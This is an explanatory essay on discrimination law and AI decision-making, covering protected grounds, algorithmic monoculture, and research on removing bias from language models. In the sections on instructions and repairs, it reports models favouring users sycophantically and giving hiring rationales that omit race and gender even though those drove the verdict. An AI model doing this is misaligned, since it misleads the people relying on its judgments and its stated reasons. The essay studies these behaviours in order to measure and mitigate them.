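A law with a closed list forbids unequal treatment only on the grounds it names. The main US federal employment statutes work this way, covering race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information. An employer who rejects applicants for their star sign or their prose style breaks none of these statutes, as long as the rule doesn't work against a listed group. The European Union's equality directives also have closed lists. In employment they cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but in lending they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin.

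The EU's Court of Justice has refused to add to the grounds protected by EU discrimination law. Wachter reviews the cases in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). In one, the court held that obesity alone is not a protected ground, so the law covers it only when it amounts to a disability. In another, a man's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if the couple had entered a civil partnership before he turned 60, but the law did not yet allow civil partnerships at that time. He argued that his age and sexual orientation together had put him at a disadvantage. The court held that combining two grounds does not create a new one.

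An open list of protected traits gives examples and leaves room for others. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, language, property or "other status", and Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the same opening words. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in light of the examples, so it doesn't accept every difference between people as a status. Article 14 applies only to the enjoyment of other Convention rights, and Article 21 applies only where a case involves EU law, so a private bank's customer may be unable to rely on either.

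### When a trait stands in for a protected one

A law with a closed list of protected traits can still cover an unlisted trait through the rule against indirect discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that indirect discrimination occurs when a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. The person complaining has to produce evidence of the disadvantage. In EU law, the defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The federal government in the US is now withdrawing from the equivalent doctrine, disparate impact, which underlies the four-fifths rule.

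*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically by surname in 2020, then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders have a surname that begins with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people and a similar share of other groups. A parent could therefore argue that a neutral rule had disadvantaged children of one ethnic origin.

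If the boards had sorted the children by day of birth, those born on the 31st might have lost the same two weeks, but they would have had no claim, because people of every origin are born on the 31st. The argument also fails if the sorting does no harm. Stinson once supervised a maths exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others, so nobody was worse off.

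Courts may also reject a link between an unprotected trait and a protected one, even when it looks obvious. According to PrivacyWeb's *Algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, the EU court refused in the 2017 *Jyske Finans* case to treat a person's country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin.

An audit's result can depend on which decisions the auditor groups together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a game-based hiring software. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant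 after correction for multiple testing.

An applicant refused a loan because of informal writing would need similar evidence, for instance that people of some ethnic origins write less formally on loan forms. People who learned the language as adults might be able to show this, but a native speaker with little schooling probably could not, because the law doesn't list education as a protected trait. Either applicant would first have to find out that style was the reason. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, but if style never appears in the model's reasoning, the lender has nothing about it to pass on.

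### The argument from artificial immutability

Wachter wants to extend discrimination law to groups that have no connection with a protected category, which she calls algorithmic groups. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others consist of people with similar mouse movements or web traffic. Wachter accepts that such groups fail the usual tests for protection. Nobody has a history of oppressing dog owners, and owning a dog is neither fixed at birth nor a fundamental choice like religion. Her argument starts instead from what the law is for:

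1. Theories of discrimination law disagree about its basis, but most agree that it protects access to goods such as education, work and credit, and so people's ability to plan their lives.
2. People can plan only if decision-makers use criteria that are stable, known, ethically acceptable, and connected to the decision by evidence or at least by intuition.
3. AI systems sort people into algorithmic groups and use the groups to decide who gets those goods.
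4. Members usually can't control whether they belong. The system may be secret, give only vague reasons or change over time. It may also rely on involuntary behaviour, such as eye movements, or on patterns for which people have no concept.
5. A trait that someone can't control is immutable in practice, even if nothing about their birth or biology fixes it.
6. The law is already suspicious of decisions based on immutable traits, because they take away people's control over their lives.

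Wachter concludes that the law should treat membership of an algorithmic group with the same suspicion as membership of a legally protected group, so that anyone who uses it needs a good reason. Her examples include Dutch insurers that charge more for addresses such as 4A, and lenders that judge people by how fast they scroll through a website or whether they use capital letters on a form.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It fits eye movements much better than dog ownership, since owners know they have a dog and could in principle give it up. Informal writing falls somewhere between the two. Applicants lack control over it mostly because they don't know that the bank prefers formal prose. If they knew, they could have a chatbot rewrite the application in a minute. The bank could solve this by publishing the criterion, but then everyone would write formally and the criterion would be useless.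 Wachter argues that transparency is not enough, since people who learn that software is tracking their eyes still can't control how their eyes move. That argument holds for eye movements but applies much less to writing style.

### Objections to wider protection

Every selection process distinguishes between people on some basis, and many scholars hold that nobody has a general right to a rational decision from a private employer or lender. Wachter agrees that discrimination law contains no such right and proposes a "right to reasonable inferences". A company would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for judging people, that the judgment is relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate and reliable. People could challenge unreasonable judgments afterwards. For example, a bank that used writing style to assess loan applicants would need evidence that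 people who write informally default more often.

Some traits that people can't control are also good grounds for a decision, such as eyesight for pilots or height in basketball. Wachter replies that artificial immutability establishes only that people lack control over a trait, and that whether a criterion is justified depends on the context. This is a fair reply, but it means that the theory does little to distinguish eyesight from scrolling speed, and we have to rely on the test of justification instead.

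Wachter rejects the seemingly simpler test of relevance for deciding which traits need protection, because AI exists to find correlations and could make almost anything look relevant, even a liking for the colour green. This goes too far, since many correlations in one set of records disappear in the next, and a lender can check whether they do. Correlations that hold up are a harder case. If informal writers really did default more often, the bank would have a reason for its rule, but a reliable borrower who writes casually would still lose the loan.

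Critics may also worry that wider protection dilutes the law. Courts could fill up with trivial claims, and a statute against every kind of unfair sorting would no longer specifically condemn racism or sexism. Wachter presents artificial immutability as an addition to the traditional categories, not a replacement, but this does not address the burden on courts and companies.

Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, legal scholars whose work Wachter draws on, give a better answer, which is that closed and open lists of protected grounds both have advantages. With a closed list, companies know what to avoid, the list reflects a democratic decision about what is unacceptable, and trivial cases stay out of court. But a company can evade a closed list by using an unlisted proxy, and such a list works poorly for combinations of grounds. A completely open rule avoids both problems, but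 judges might then have to decide whether it is fair to tax the owners of different cars differently.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend that the law list protected traits as examples, which courts can extend, and give defendants a general right to justify the treatment. Courts would demand very strong reasons for a distinction by race and accept weaker ones for a distinction by postcode, so the law could cover more traits without treating them all as equally serious. They also doubt that immutability is a good test of which traits to protect, because universities may select for intelligence, which nobody chooses, and the law protects religion even though people can change it.

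Under their proposal, the refused applicant could challenge the bank directly, without proving any link to ethnicity. The bank would have to show that writing style helps predict repayment and that using it is proportionate. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes separate rules for each sector. A rule for lending could specify which facts about an applicant a bank may use.

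### The same arbitrary rule at every bank

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single lender normally wrongs nobody by making an arbitrary decision, meaning one that serves the lender's own aims badly. A bank that refuses good borrowers because of their prose loses money, but the borrowers have no right to demand that it pursue profit efficiently. The bank does wrong them if it breaks a promise to use certain criteria, or if it refuses them for a reason that is bad in itself, such as race.

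Creel and Hellman take a different view when many lenders use the same tool, or different tools trained on the same data. An applicant misjudged by one bank can try another, but can't get credit if every lender makes the same mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) likewise treats rejection by every system as much worse than rejection by all but one. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't have. Even an accurate rule may lack one, because its benefit to lenders may not outweigh the harm to the people it excludes. On this view, a single bank may reject applicants for writing informally, but it would be wrong for nearly all banks to do so.

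If three banks each refuse 20% of applicants and decide independently, all three will refuse only 0.8% of people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a model, all three will refuse the same 20%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the share of people rejected by every bank by the share expected if the decisions were independent, which here gives 20 / 0.8 = 25. The measure does not account for accuracy, so it could also be high for three banks that correctly identified the same bad risks.

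Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without a job. Suppose two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates. If they share a ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and one person is left without a job. The same number are left out if the firms' rankings differ. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out in both cases. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms.

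Their reply is convincing about the number of people without jobs, but less so about loans. A bank can often lend to everyone it considers a good risk, so a variety of models would probably allow more people to borrow. Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people miss out every time, because a person rejected in every search is worse off than one rejected once.

### How often the same people fail everywhere

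The best evidence comes from the pymetrics records, because Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same applicant from one employer to another. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each application carried that risk independently, about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten positions would be rejected from all ten. The actual share was 4%. The one-in-6,000 figure is rough because it ignores differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

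Part of the cause is that forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection at one meant a rejection at the others. Pymetrics also kept people's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

The rest of the pattern may have an innocent explanation. Weak applicants would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately and well, and the study did not test whether the games predict performance at work. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this pattern with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had invented the applicants and made them fairly similar, so few were weak enough for every firm to reject.

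When Bommasani and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone in the records applied to all 1,746 positions, at least one model recommended each person. With more realistic application behaviour, people would need to send 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. These figures cover only the first screening, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screening is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

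Banks that all used the same general-purpose language model would probably make more similar mistakes than employers whose pymetrics models were trained on their own staff. Żatuchin's analysis of AI-written text suggests that even different language models can have the same preference. But Creel and Hellman's objection to the bank's refusal depends on how often lenders' models reject the same informal writers, and we can't learn that from the pymetrics study.

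### Whether the group has to matter to society

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination requires a socially salient group, one that affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. According to Wachter, most scholars accept some version of this requirement. Race and sex meet it, but bushy eyebrows, an example from the philosopher Sophia Moreau, do not. One argument for the requirement is that disadvantages accumulate when they follow a person from school to work to housing. By contrast, a group created by an algorithm may exist for only a few months in one company's software.

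Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher of discrimination, rejects the requirement. He thinks the wrong lies in failing to respect someone as an individual, so in principle it can involve any trait, even a favourite colour. He points to the US law that forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate based on genetic information. It protects people predisposed to a disease, although society has not traditionally stigmatized them.

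Part of this disagreement is about the word "discrimination". Moreau accepts that denying basic goods to a random set of people is wrong, but would not call it discrimination. Creel and Hellman's objection doesn't require a socially salient group, since a rule shared across a sector could shut out a single person. Someone who thinks discrimination requires such a group can therefore still condemn a sector-wide refusal, but would look for a remedy outside discrimination law.

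Informal writers are a borderline case. People judge each other's writing at school, at work and in dealings with officials, and often associate it with class and education, so informal writers are a more salient group than people who scroll quickly. If the bank's refusal adds to disadvantages they face elsewhere, a defender of the salience view could call it discrimination. On Eidelson's account, the answer depends more on what else the bank knew about the applicant. If the file showed ten years of on-time repayments, a bank that refused the loan because of the applicant's writing would have ignored much better evidence of how that person handles debt.

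## Can a bias be removed once it is found?

A bank that wants its language model to stop favouring formal prose can instruct the model to ignore style, remove stylistic differences from applications before the model reads them, retrain the model, or alter the model's activations while it runs. Writing an instruction takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious place to start.

### Instructions against bias

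Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on 111 real CVs from IT workers. They changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked commercial and open models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a brief legal reminder to a long statement on fair hiring. In this simple test, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

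The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, the open model Mistral Small's bias in favour of Black applicants rose from about 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. The largest gap was about 12 points. Models also favoured women over men, though generally by less. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants or women.

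Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Meta's text praises diversity, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams, describing the applicant's government IT skills as transferable. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in government. The test still lacked a detailed job description, so real prompts could produce larger or smaller gaps.

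Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found problems even without company details. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the same model's "blind" answer, given when the text left out race and gender. Instructions not to discriminate reduced the favoured groups' average advantage but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 4.85 in log-odds, a scale on which a shift of 3.85 turns an even chance of "yes" into 98%. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender raised the distance to 9.24. Log-odds can shift without changing the verdict, which may be why Karvonen and Marks saw almost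 no bias in their simple test.

Worked examples may reduce bias more than prohibitions do. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examined programs that language models write to make decisions about people. Restricting which attributes a program could use did not reliably reduce bias by itself. Examples with written-out reasoning reduced bias across the attributes tested, including some not usually regarded as protected.

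### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and gender from the activations of four open models. For race, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about Black and white people, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After rescaling, this gives a direction u, a list of numbers along which the two groups differ.
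3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model reads a CV, replace each list of activations v with

v − ((v · u) − b) × u,

where v · u is the position of v along the direction. If the groups' averages are 4 and 0, every token ends up at 2, and the rest of its activations stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

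The edit cut the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the CV gave no name. Models favoured anonymous applicants who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those in a Georgetown or Emory group. These colleges differ in more than race, but race was probably the main reason for the preference, because an edit derived from other texts about race and gender removed most of it.

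The cost varied between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring test:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

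The edit probably made Gemma-3 12B more lenient as well as less biased. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias, but that seems insufficient to explain this model's 13.5-point rise in average acceptance. If a model accepts one group 12 points more often than another of equal size, raising the second group to the level of the first lifts the average by only 6 points.

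Unknown biases are hard to remove because the first step requires two sets of texts that differ in a named trait. The bank could build a direction for formality only after somebody suspected a bias involving formality. *Fairness Pruning*, which locates individual neurons that react to demographic attributes, likewise starts from pairs of prompts that differ in a chosen attribute. A search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues can identify some biases, but the edit does nothing about those the search misses. Some traits also carry information that a decision needs, such as fluency in English when choosing a translator, and an edit that hid them would make the decision worse.

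### Training against biases nobody has named

A developer would naturally retrain the model, and can also correct the data or reward that caused the bias, as OpenAI did with the goblins. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), fine-tuning on reworded versions of biased prompts raised one Llama model's score for resisting bias from 54.7% to 88.9%. Scores for general knowledge changed by less than a point.

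*Open-DeBias* describes an attempt to reduce some kinds of bias by training on a few others. The method leaves the original model unchanged and trains adapters, small modules inserted between the model's layers. The researchers trained them on 500 BBQ questions for each of five categories: age, gender, disability, religion and socio-economic status. When the text didn't give enough information to answer the question, the model was trained to favour "unknown" and to rate the remaining answers as equally likely.

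The researchers then tested categories that the adapters had not seen. These are the shares of ambiguous questions that the model DeBERTa answered correctly, compared with an earlier repair called BMBI:

| Unseen category | With Open-DeBias | With BMBI |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 96% | 45% |
| Physical appearance | 95% | 49% |
| Race or ethnicity | 95% | 37% |
| Sexual orientation | 100% | 59% |

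The model also answered at least 91% of the informative questions correctly, so it was not just answering "unknown" every time. A multilingual model trained the same way in English reached 84% on a Korean version. On the researchers' own 31-category test, adapters trained on categories such as age and weather also improved answers about cleanliness and mealtimes.

This is good evidence that a model can learn not to guess, but weaker evidence that its underlying preferences are gone. The correct answer to every ambiguous question is "unknown", whatever the category, so a model can do well on all of them by learning one general rule. A CV screener has to accept or reject candidates, and that rule doesn't help it choose between two qualified people. The main tests also used multiple-choice questions and models much smaller than current chatbots.

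Another approach is to look for unwanted cues in a model's mistakes. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compares examples that an image classifier gets wrong with ones it gets confidently right, has other models suggest what differs, and retrains the classifier on edited pictures in which the suspected cue varies. With automatically generated edits, this method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but it did less well than with exact edits. Bad edits can also teach a model the wrong thing. If a rewrite meant to change a CV's style also deletes ten years of experience, and the training label is still "accept", the model learns that experience doesn't matter. In Alavi's most fragile simulation, one such error among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy for the worst-served group to zero, though standard safeguards against overfitting made the model more tolerant of these errors.

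### Repairs that create other biases

Attempts to remove a bias can overcorrect. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT imagined who had written sentences in the style of a schoolchild. GPT-3.5 attributed 54% of the stereotypically masculine sentences to girls but only 5% of the stereotypically feminine ones to boys. It attributed a sentence about loving football to a girl in all ten trials. The gap was smaller in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 also strongly disagreed with harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but its agreement with harassing a man averaged 3.3 on a seven-point scale.

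Fulgu and Capraro attribute these asymmetries to training for inclusion, partly because GPT's explanations of its choices often mentioned diversity. But such explanations are weak evidence, and they had no versions of the models without that training for comparison. A general tendency to make invented characters girls would also produce the pattern in the sentences, though not the answers about harassment. The same uncertainty about the cause applies to the preference for Black and female applicants that Karvonen and Marks found.

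Two other cases link the overshoot to a repair more directly. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 both sides of disputes and asked it to judge them. It usually favoured the user, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other person. In a further test of *Open-DeBias*, the model RoBERTa preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences about age 67% of the time before the repair and 34% of the time after it, which is almost as far from an even split in the other direction.

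Repairing one bias can also affect others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four repairs to ten small models: an instruction, two edits of activations and an edit of parameters. Each repair targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers tested all four afterwards. They scored each model as

coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

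where coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. The score improved significantly for the targeted category in only 20.6% of runs. It fell significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other categories.

Less coherent text can lower a score without any new bias, so these figures don't show how often one bias replaced another. The edits were also cruder than Karvonen and Marks's, which adjusted every layer and moved activations to a midpoint instead of deleting the direction. But Karvonen and Marks measured only race and gender, so their edit could have changed the treatment of informal writers without their noticing.

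Alavi explains how removing a cue can hurt people even if the model's reliance on every other cue stays the same. Suppose a screener adds 4 points for experience, 6 for formal writing and 3 for a private school, subtracts the same amounts when they are missing, and interviews anyone with a total above zero. An experienced, informal writer from a private school scores 4 − 6 + 3 = 1 and gets an interview. If the employer removes the school cue, the same person loses the 3 points that partly offset the penalty for informal writing, scores −2 and is rejected.

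Alavi proved that, in a simple model of this kind, removing more cues never lowers accuracy for the worst-served group, although it can lower accuracy for other groups. Removing every cue is unnecessary. If the employer had removed style instead of school, every experienced applicant would have scored at least 4 − 3 = 1. Neural networks trained on images showed a similar pattern. An employer who checks only the gap between schools would miss the informal writers who lost their interviews.

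### Whether a repair survives the next model

No published study appears to have followed a repair from one model version to the next, but recent work has tested for the biases themselves. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs between September 2025 and October 2026.

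The preference for elite founders changed in size and form between DeepSeek models. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. A fix that equalized the amounts would have left most of the newer model's bias in place. Even the same dated version of GPT-4.1 showed a different overall pattern of preferences a year later, though no single change was significant under the strictest test.

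Newer models are not reliably less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five OpenAI models and found that some biases rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A developer who reduces a bias using a direction computed from a model's activations has to recompute it for a model with different parameters. Developers can easily reuse an instruction with another model, but it may not have the same effect.

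### What a deployer can do without the parameters

The best-supported option is to remove the trait from the input. Christian and Mazor removed race and gender from each case, had a copy of the model answer it, and gave that answer to the original model. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and no significant demographic bias remained. They were worse at removing this information themselves. Told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns. A deployer should therefore remove the details with separate software and check the result.

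Removing names leaves other clues, as the alumni groups showed, and no one can remove the style from a letter. An employer could have applicants fill in a form with short factual answers, which would give the model less prose to judge, but none of these studies tested that.

Paired tests before release can show whether the chosen repair works. Karvonen and Marks's results are a strong reason to run them with the full prompt, the company's real details and a realistic acceptance rate. If the verdict differs between the two versions in a fifth of pairs, an employer needs about 625 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates for one trait chosen in advance. After a repair, the employer should also test other traits, in combination where possible.

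There is less evidence that human review helps. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends an extra click or a disclaimer at important decisions, so that people are less likely to accept an AI's answer automatically. But less reliance on AI does not guarantee less bias. In the Dutch student-grant checks, most of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to visit. A reviewer who reads one plausible rejection at a time also can't see a gap of a few points. Having reviewers judge a random sample before they see the model's decisions would at least provide an independent comparison.

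Finally, deployers need to repeat the tests. In Facchini's study, the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while three other models showed no reliable change. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes and a record of the version behind every response. That record won't show changes to filters or settings around the same model, so a deployer also needs to test at regular intervals. A deployer that ran an open model on its own computers could decide when anything changes. New York City accepts a bias audit for a year, but none of the providers Facchini examined promises more than six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice where their policies required six.
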